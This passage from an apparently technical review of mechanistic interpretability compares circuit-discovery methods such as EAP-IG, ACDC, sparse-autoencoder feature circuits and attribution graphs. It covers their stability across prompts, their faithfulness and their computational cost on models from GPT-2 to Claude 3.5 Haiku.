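They compared CEAP with EAP-IG on GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B, again with IOI, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement. From about 10,000 prompts per task, they drew four sets of 1,000 and compared the resulting circuits separately for each sentence template. CEAP's circuits overlapped as much as EAP-IG's or more, and were about as faithful. Both methods used 200 steps, so the gain does not come from a finer approximation of the path. At least some of the instability therefore comes from how EAP-IG computes its scores, and a better formula can remove it.

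### Different sentences, different edges

Even with better scoring, circuits differed across templates. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 Small. The circuits fell into two groups, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. The groups matched the prompts' templates, such as "The [noun] from the [nouns]" and "The [nouns] that the [noun]". Results were similar for the IOI and Greater-Than tasks and for Pythia-160M.

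This seems to conflict with the overlap of around 0.8 that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrases. One likely reason for the difference is that they averaged scores over whole datasets before choosing edges, while the templates here differ in grammar and each prompt has its own circuit.

Wu and colleagues conclude that finding a complete circuit for a task may be impossible, since people can express a task in endless ways. In one case, a patch that favoured plural verbs on one prompt favoured singular verbs on another. They also tested models trained to have few nonzero weights, hoping they would use one circuit for all templates. Circuits for different templates overlapped more as the weights became sparser, but so did circuits for unrelated tasks. The argument has a gap, because low overlap does not prove that the circuits compute different things. A stronger test would run each template's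 circuit on the other templates.

*Beyond Patching* builds rewording into the search. Its method, Spectral Circuit Analysis, uses gradients with respect to the model's weights instead of its activations, and it needs no corrupted prompts to find a circuit:

1. Write five paraphrases of each of 100 examples, and average the gradients over each set of paraphrases.
2. For the attention heads in each layer, and separately for the MLP, stack the 100 averages and use singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for 95% of their squared size.
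3. Score each head or MLP matrix by its share of those directions, multiplied by how consistently the layer's gradients point the same way.

Averaging gradients over paraphrases is meant to preserve what the task needs and reduce the effect of surface wording. How well this works depends on the task. The average distance between the gradients of paraphrases was 13% of the distance between examples for one version of subject–verb agreement, 57% for IOI and 81% for a task about coloured objects.

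The tests covered twelve tasks in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M. On GPT-2 Small, the method ranked attention heads about as well as EAP and EAP-IG, and sometimes better. On IOI, its top ten heads all belonged to the circuit found by hand, as did EAP-IG's. These results support the method as an alternative whose prompts need less careful matching. But the main experiments measured how well the selected heads account for the behaviour, not whether new paraphrases lead to the same heads, so the claim of greater consistency remains largely untested.

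### Dividing by a small number

A circuit that is faithful on average can be very unfaithful on particular prompts. Wu and colleagues measure unfaithfulness as the distance between a circuit's faithfulness and 1. On one agreement prompt, this distance was 0.27 for a circuit with 31 edges and about 80 for a larger circuit.

Miller and colleagues found on IOI that such ratios can become very large when the full model's metric barely changes between the corrupted and clean prompts. If the model's metric changes by 0.5 and the circuit's by 0.4, the gap is 0.1, and unfaithfulness, which is the gap divided by the model's change, is 0.2. If the model's metric changes by only 0.005 and the circuit's by 0.105, the gap is still 0.1, but unfaithfulness is 20. The experiments fit this explanation, since unfaithfulness was highest on prompts where the model's change was close to zero, while the undivided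 gap tended to be smaller there. Both patterns appeared even when each prompt had its own circuit, so averaging scores over prompts can't be the main cause.

The extreme values are thus mostly an artefact, but part of the pattern is real. On prompts with a weak response, the scores are spread over more edges, so a circuit of fixed size contains a smaller share of the total. Wu and colleagues explain that the most important edges respond most strongly when the behaviour is strong, while minor edges change little. A circuit can therefore miss a larger proportion of a weak response, even though the amount it misses is small.

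### Exact patching varies too

Makou and colleagues found the same instability with ACDC, which uses exact patching. They were testing whether Pythia models use different circuits to copy rare and common words. They made four groups of words by frequency, plus a control group that followed the natural frequencies, and ran ACDC on three independent sets of prompts for each of the five groups, which gave 15 circuits per model.

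| Model | Overlap, same frequency group | Overlap, different groups | Accuracy of edges common to all groups | Accuracy on another set from the same group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 71% | 99.0% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 67% | 99.8% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 53% | 99.9% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 45% | 100.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 14% | 101.7% |

The fourth column is a percentage of the whole circuit's accuracy, and the last is a percentage of its accuracy on the set where ACDC found it. In Pythia-1.4B, two runs on similar prompts shared well under half of their edges, but each circuit worked just as well on the other run's prompts. Frequency made little further difference.

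The edges outside the common core also helped across groups. In Pythia-1.4B, adding one group's remaining edges to the core raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that group and by 73 on the others. Makou and colleagues describe the added edges as unique to one group, but the gains equal the entire gap between the core and the full circuit, so the added edges probably include all of that group's edges outside the core. A less strict core, made of edges found in at least three of the five groups, recovered at least 99% of the gap in all models above 70 million parameters. The results for subject–verb agreement were similar, with different edges but nearly equal performance across groups.

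To check that these tests can detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers in which one cue called for copying from the prompt and another for recalling a memorised answer. In the six models where ablation confirmed separate routes, the circuits for the two cues had an overlap of 0.21, and the edges specific to one route did not help with the other.

Exact patching therefore does not guarantee a stable circuit. But these experiments don't measure how much instability gradient estimates add. Whether ACDC removes an edge depends on which edges it has already removed, so its search can magnify a small difference between samples. Méloux and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring each edge independently, but they built circuits only from gradient estimates. Ranking edges by exact and estimated scores on the same samples, then comparing the stability of the resulting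 circuits, would measure how much instability the estimates add.

### Consistent for the wrong reason

A method that always returned the same components would have perfect overlap, so *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measures specificity as well as consistency. It covers two Gemma 2 models, two Llama 3.2 models and Qwen3-4B on six tasks: IOI, addition, Boolean logic, colour questions and two sets of science questions. The researchers kept the top 10% of components for each prompt, and defined a task's circuit as the components kept on at least half of 1,000 prompts.

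| | Heads and MLP layers, EAP-IG | Heads and MLP layers, RelP | MLP neurons, EAP-IG | MLP neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of a prompt's circuit that is in the task's circuit | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Extra loss of accuracy from ablating the task's own circuit | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

The second row compares a task's own circuit with the circuits of the other five tasks. When circuits were made of whole heads and MLP layers, the same components recurred across prompts, but removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own. Circuits made of neurons were specific to a task but changed on nearly every prompt.

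The EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, more than twice the overlap between the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task. MLP layers explain much of this, because circuits that contain most of a model's MLP layers will look similar whatever the task. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, of which 26 are MLP layers, so a 10% circuit contains 23 components. In the two Gemma models, MLP layers made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG circuit.

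The contrast between components and neurons appeared with both methods, and repeating the experiment with mean ablation instead of zero ablation led to the same conclusions. The contrast therefore probably depends more on how finely researchers divide the model than on either gradient rule, although the study did not check this with exact patching.

### Noise or several good circuits

The instability could mean that the model has a single best circuit and the method misses parts of it because of small samples or inaccurate scores. It could also mean that several circuits of similar size perform the task equally well and the method happens to return one of them. CEAP's improvement supports the first explanation for some of the variation. The success of ACDC's circuits on each other's prompts suggests the second but is not conclusive, because two circuits might share every edge that matters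 and differ only in edges that neither needs.

Using more prompts would show how much of the variation between runs is noise, since reducing noise should increase the overlap between circuits. Higher overlap wouldn't rule out several good circuits, because a fixed ranking of edges selects the same one every time. To test whether there are others, a researcher can identify edges that one circuit cannot work without, forbid them and search again. If the search finds an equally small and accurate circuit, there was more than one. If a thorough search finds none, the forbidden edges were necessary, and any run that left them out made an error.

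*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind on IOI. Circuits from separate searches often had little overlap, but three edges kept recurring. Removing these edges from the circuits lowered average accuracy to 52.3%. When the researchers excluded them from the search, a method that learns a mask over the edges could no longer find a circuit with more than 80% accuracy. But when the researchers split the prompts by the order of the two names and searched each half separately, they found accurate circuits that contained none of the three edges and used less than 3.5% of the model's edges.

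The answer depends on how broadly one defines the task. The search found no good alternative to the three edges for IOI as a whole, though one may still exist. It did find an alternative for each word order separately. This fits the template results and suggests that some disagreement between circuits comes from averaging over prompts that the model can handle in different ways. I expect estimation noise to explain more of the disagreement near the cutoff, where a few extra prompts can change an edge's rank.

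### What a proof would add

All these tests use a finite set of prompts. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) automates circuit discovery using neural network verification, a family of techniques for proving that a network's output stays within bounds over a whole range of inputs. The framework can guarantee that a circuit remains faithful for every input in a continuous range, or when the parts outside it are replaced with any values in a given range. The second guarantee answers the objection that a circuit may pass only because of the particular values used to ablate the rest.

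Verification is practical mainly for networks far smaller than current language models. A guarantee for the neighbourhood around a word's embedding would also not cover a reworded sentence, because most points in that neighbourhood are not words.

The framework can also prove several forms of minimality, such as that no edge can be removed without making the circuit unfaithful. A minimal circuit is not necessarily unique, because if two heads are redundant, a circuit through either one can be both faithful and minimal.

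## Cost on large models and with many fine-grained features

Researchers must score every edge again whenever they repeat a search with new prompts, another ablation or another estimator, so the computation needed for each round limits how thoroughly they can test a circuit. The totals below measure this computation in forward passes. By convention, a backward pass counts as two, because in training it computes gradients for both the activations and the weights. Attribution needs only the activation gradients, so the totals slightly overstate the computation that gradient methods use.

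### Counting passes

Suppose a researcher scores all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 Small on 1,000 prompt pairs. Exact patching runs each pair's two prompts once and then makes one forward pass per edge, or about 32.5 million passes in all. EAP makes two forward passes and one backward pass per pair, which is equivalent to 4,000 forward passes in all if a backward pass counts as two forward passes. EAP-IG with five steps makes six forward and five backward passes per pair, or 16,000 by the same count, and 17,000 if the program runs the clean prompt once more to store its activations.

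A model with *L* layers of *H* heads has roughly 1.5*L*²*H*² edges. The table shows how the totals change with the model and the data.

| Model and data | Edges | Exact edge patching | EAP | EAP-IG, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 1,000 pairs | 32,491 | 32.5 million | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Twice as many layers | 134,245 | 134 million | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Twice as many heads per layer | 121,915 | 122 million | 4,000 | 16,000 |
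| Prompts twice as long | 32,491 | 32.5 million | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Twice as many pairs | 32,491 | 65 million | 8,000 | 32,000 |
| GPT-2 XL, 1,000 pairs | 2,235,025 | 2.2 billion | 4,000 | 16,000 |

Doubling the number of layers also roughly doubles the computation in each pass, so exact patching takes about eight times as much computation in total and EAP about twice as much. Doubling the prompt length at least doubles the computation per pass for every method.

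When each token position is treated separately, the number of components to patch grows with prompt length. Kramár and colleagues give the example of Chinchilla 70B, which has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a 1,024-token prompt. At a tenth of a second per pass, patching them one by one would take more than eight years for a single prompt pair. Attribution patching would still need only the equivalent of four passes.

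### Measured times

In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) timed the methods on a single IOI prompt in GPT-2 Large, using one A100 GPU. ACDC took about five hours, while EAP and EAP-IG each took less than ten seconds. GPT-2 Large has 810,703 edges by the count above, so pass counts alone would suggest that ACDC takes up to 200,000 times as long as EAP. The measurements show only that it took at least 1,800 times as long. Pass counts can overstate the difference because ACDC can skip many edges, and a program that finishes in seconds spends much of that time on fixed overheads.

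Their timings for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has 386,713 edges, also show these overheads. The test used astronomy questions from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

| Task | Time |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG with 5 steps, including evaluation of the circuit | 4.3 s |
| EAP-IG with 20 steps, including evaluation | 9.5 s |
| EAP-IG with 1,000 steps, including evaluation | 237.5 s |
| Keeping the 100,000 highest-scoring edges | under 0.1 s |
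| Building a 100,000-edge circuit backwards from the output | 274.8 s |

Each extra step takes about 0.23 seconds, so with five steps, most of the 4.3 seconds is spent on something other than gradients. Building the circuit backwards from the output, as Hanna and colleagues do, took far longer than scoring the edges. Wu and Barez found that keeping the highest-scoring edges gave similar results to building backwards on three tasks in GPT-2 Small, so they kept the highest-scoring edges.

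### What pass counts leave out

A forward pass can discard each layer's activations once the next layer has used them. Back-propagation uses them again, so the program must either store them or recompute them with extra forward passes. A GPU can therefore have enough memory to run exact patching on a model but not to compute gradients.

EAP also stores the difference between each sender's clean and corrupted outputs. Llama-3-8B has 1,057 senders, each of which outputs 4,096 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, the differences for a 1,000-token prompt take up 8.7 gigabytes, on top of about 16 gigabytes for the model's weights. Storing each head's output before it is projected into the residual stream, when it has only 128 numbers per token, reduces this to about 0.5 gigabytes. The program then has to apply the projection when it computes the scores.

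Low numerical precision is a particular problem for exact patching, which subtracts two nearly equal results. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. If a patch changes a logit of 20 by 0.01, logits stored in this format will show either no change or one that is much too large. Gradient scores avoid this subtraction at the output, but low precision can still distort small activation differences and gradients. To rank thousands of tiny effects, researchers should compute at least the final steps in 32-bit precision.

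Scoring edges separately at each token position multiplies their number. For a 15-token prompt, GPT-2 Small has 487,365 position-specific edges. Exact patching needs a separate pass for each one, whereas EAP already computes a product at every position and can simply skip the sum over positions. But averaging position-specific scores over prompts makes sense only if each position plays the same role in every prompt.

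In experiments by Hanna and colleagues on GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, measuring the circuits' faithfulness was the slowest step, taking longer than finding the circuits. The measurement time grew with the number of components in the circuit.

### Features in place of neurons

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers look for circuits among features instead. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separately trained network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features chosen from a large dictionary:

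*x* = Σ_i *f*_i *v*_i + *b* + ε

Here *v*_i is the direction of feature *i*, *f*_i is how active the feature is, *b* is a constant and ε is the autoencoder's reconstruction error.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of all six layers of Pythia-70M. With three dictionaries per layer and 32,768 features in each, there are 589,824 features at every token position, 48 times the number of MLP neurons. Most of them are inactive on any given prompt. A feature that is inactive on both the clean and the corrupted prompt has a patching effect of exactly zero, so there is no need to test it.

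Sparsity can make exact patching more practical because only active features need testing. Kramár and colleagues cite SAEs with only 10 to 20 active features per token for a layer of about 500 neurons, which cuts the number of components to test by a factor of 20 to 50. A prompt pair needs somewhat more tests than a single prompt, because features active on either prompt must be tested. It is unclear whether SAEs for the largest models can be this sparse and still reconstruct activations well.

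### Scoring features with gradients

Marks and colleagues insert the sum above into the model's forward pass. Because it includes ε, the activation keeps its original value and the model's output doesn't change, but each feature becomes a component with its own gradient. By the chain rule, attribution patching gives feature *i* the score

(*f*′_i − *f*_i) (*v*_i · ∇_x *m*)

where *f*′_i is its activation on the corrupted prompt. If *v*_i is (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient at *x* is (0.4, −0.2), their product is 0.08. A feature that falls from 5 to 0 then has a score of −0.4. The reconstruction error ε gets a score in the same way, so the circuit also records how much of the behaviour passes through parts that the SAE can't describe.

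The program has to treat ε as a constant when it computes a feature's gradient. Since ε is defined as *x* minus the reconstruction, it would otherwise cancel the effect of any change to a feature, and every feature's gradient would be zero.

Marks and colleagues found that attribution patching gave accurate estimates for most features but underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream, where Nanda had also expected problems. They therefore used their layer-by-layer version of integrated gradients, with ten steps. Pythia-70M has at least 13 groups of components to process in sequence, so their method takes the equivalent of about 390 forward passes per pair, compared with four for attribution patching.

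For an edge from feature *u* to feature *d*, they multiply the change in *u* by the gradient of *d* with respect to *u*, and then by the gradient of the metric with respect to *d*. For edges between neighbouring points of the residual stream, they subtract the effects that pass through the intervening attention and MLP layers, since those layers have their own edges.

The researchers tested the method on four kinds of subject–verb agreement. Fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance, while neuron circuits needed about 1,500 neurons to account for half. This comparison favours the feature circuits because it counts each error term, a vector of 512 numbers, as a single unit. Removing the error terms from the residual stream severely damaged performance. The tests kept everything before the third layer intact because early features tend to respond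 to specific words that may not appear in new prompts. The circuit they interpreted in detail had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21, so it left most of the behaviour unexplained.

Finding these circuits takes so little computation that it could be done automatically for thousands of behaviours. The main obstacle on larger models is training the sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which isn't included in counts of the forward and backward passes needed for attribution.

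### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced part of the model with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and help reproduce the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They trained transcoders for a small 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. The largest had 10 million and 30 million features respectively.

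With its MLPs replaced in this way, the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. To study one prompt, the researchers correct the replacement until it matches the original exactly:

1. Run the original model and record its attention patterns and normalisation denominators.
2. Replace the MLP outputs with the transcoder's reconstructions.
3. Add an error term at each layer and position to make up the difference.
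4. Keep the attention patterns, denominators and error terms fixed.

With these quantities frozen, the input to each feature is a linear function of the earlier features. The edge from feature *s* to feature *t* is the activation of *s* times a fixed weight, and the edges into *t* add up to its input before the activation function. For example, if two features with activations of 3 and 2 have weights of 0.5 and −0.25 into a third, the edges are 1.5 and −0.5, and the third feature's input is 1.0. Computing the edges requires no corrupted prompt, and the direct edges have no Taylor error inside the replacement model. However, the replacement model is itself an approximation and may not work the same way as the original model.

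An attribution graph takes more computation than EAP because it links features to each other as well as to the output, which requires a backward pass from each target feature. The largest Haiku transcoder has an average of 235 active features per token. A 20-token prompt would therefore have about 4,700 active features out of 600 million feature-position pairs. Linking them all would take about 4,700 backward passes and could produce up to 11 million edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune the graphs, typically to a tenth of the nodes, which reduces the share of the behaviour explained by about 20%.

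Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced *circuit-tracer*, a library for producing attribution graphs for popular open-weight models. The library needs trained transcoders, so users still have to train them for any model that doesn't already have them.

### What the frozen parts leave unexplained

A graph made with attention frozen shows what information heads move but not why they attend where they do. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt". Haiku's graph shows "Sally" leading directly to the prediction "Sally" but omits the induction step, in which a head finds the earlier "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it. Patching queries and keys can reveal this step, and the researchers describe its absence as a kind of regression from earlier methods. Similarly, the graph for a multiple-choice question about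 the end of the Second World War traces the answer to a feature on the correct option but doesn't show how the model recognised that option as correct.

Error terms also leave gaps in the graph, because they affect later features but have no inputs of their own. For Haiku, the normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. On an obfuscated request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error terms, so the graph couldn't show what led the model to refuse. Graphs also omit inactive features by default, even when the model's answer depends on their being suppressed.

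To check a graph, the researchers change a group of features in the original model and see whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, one group of features tracks the last digits and another tracks the approximate size of the sum. Reversing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, so the approximate size stayed the same but the last digit changed. Doing the same for 9 gave 91, but by the same logic it should have given 92.

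These interventions confirm the two separate routes but are coarse. The researchers usually changed several features at once and chose the range of layers that produced the largest effect. They also kept the attention patterns frozen, so the tests could not detect influence through attention. In a broader test, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first. The replacement model predicted the effects of changes fairly well one layer later, but its errors grew over further layers.

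### Results on the largest models

Exact patching of large components is feasible even on very large models. In 2023, Tom Lieberum and colleagues applied it to Chinchilla 70B to study how the model outputs the letter of the right answer in multiple-choice questions. That model has 5,120 heads and 80 MLP layers, so patching each one separately would take only 5,200 passes per prompt pair. Exact patching of edges is much harder. In MIB, Mueller and colleagues ran it on models with up to 0.5 billion parameters, and Makou and colleagues ran ACDC on models with up to 1.4 billion.

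Two studies from 2026 measured the faithfulness of edge circuits in models with 8 billion parameters. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) studied steering vectors, which are added to a model's activations to make it refuse or comply with requests. It used EAP-IG with ten steps to compare steered and unsteered runs. In Qwen3-8B, about 16,100 of the 195,865 edges from the steered layer onwards recovered 85% of the steering effect, averaged over whole responses. The remaining edges alone recovered almost none of it.

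Wu and Barez looked for circuits that explain a model's answer to a single question. They scored the edges of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the question and on reworded versions of it, built a circuit from each set of scores and kept the best one. Circuits with 5,000 of the model's 1,592,881 edges scored 0.4 on average, where 1 means the circuit matches the model and 0 means it misses by at least the difference between the clean and corrupted prompts. Since they chose each circuit by its score on the same question, 0.4 is probably too high an estimate of how well the method finds the model's mechanism. But selection alone doesn't explain the result, because in a similar test on the 1-billion-parameter model, the best of ten random circuits stayed near 0.2 until the circuits had more than 50,000 edges.

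The table sets these beside other results on large models.

| Model | Parts studied | Method | What the researchers checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla 70B | heads and MLP layers | exact patching | measured effects directly |
| Qwen3-32B | neurons in three layers | attribution patching with a learned correction | exact effects, on 10 to 40 prompts per task |
| Pythia-12B | head inputs and outputs, neurons | AtP\* | exact effects, mostly on single prompt pairs |
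| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | all edges | EAP-IG | faithfulness on single questions |
| Qwen3-8B | edges after the steered layer | EAP-IG | faithfulness over whole responses |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (size not published) | transcoder features | attribution graphs | interventions on groups of features |

Researchers have compared gradient estimates with exact effects in a 32-billion-parameter model, but only for neurons in a few layers. For edges, the evidence at 8 billion parameters is about whole circuits, not the accuracy of individual scores.

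### Screening with gradients, then checking

The common practice is to use gradients to choose a short list and exact patching to check it. For edges in a large model, the steps are:

1. Score every edge with EAP or EAP-IG on all the prompt pairs.
2. Patch the highest-scoring edges exactly, on some or all of the pairs, and discard those with small effects.
3. Test random groups of the remaining components for large effects that the gradient missed.
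4. Build a circuit and measure its faithfulness on new prompts.

For GPT-2 XL, five-step EAP-IG on 1,000 pairs takes the equivalent of 16,000 passes, and checking the top 1,000 edges on 100 of those pairs takes another 100,000. Patching every edge on every pair would take about 19,000 times as many passes as this total of 116,000. Because the checks take up most of the total, the number of edges and pairs checked affects compute more than whether the screening uses one gradient step or five.

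Kramár and colleagues suggest skipping the third step if missing a component would do little harm, and also skipping the exact checks if false positives are acceptable too. The fourth step is necessary for any claim about a circuit.

| Setting | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| Whole heads or layers, few prompts | exact patching of everything |
| Edges of a small model, few prompts | exact patching or ACDC |
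| Edges of a larger model, or many prompts | EAP-IG, then exact checks and a faithfulness test |
| Neurons at every token position | attribution patching or AtP\*, then exact checks |
| SAE features, few of them active | exact patching of the active features |
| SAE features, many of them active | gradient scores, then exact checks |
| The steps behind one answer, with transcoders available | an attribution graph, then interventions on its main features |
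| Behaviour that depends on where heads attend | patching of queries and keys |
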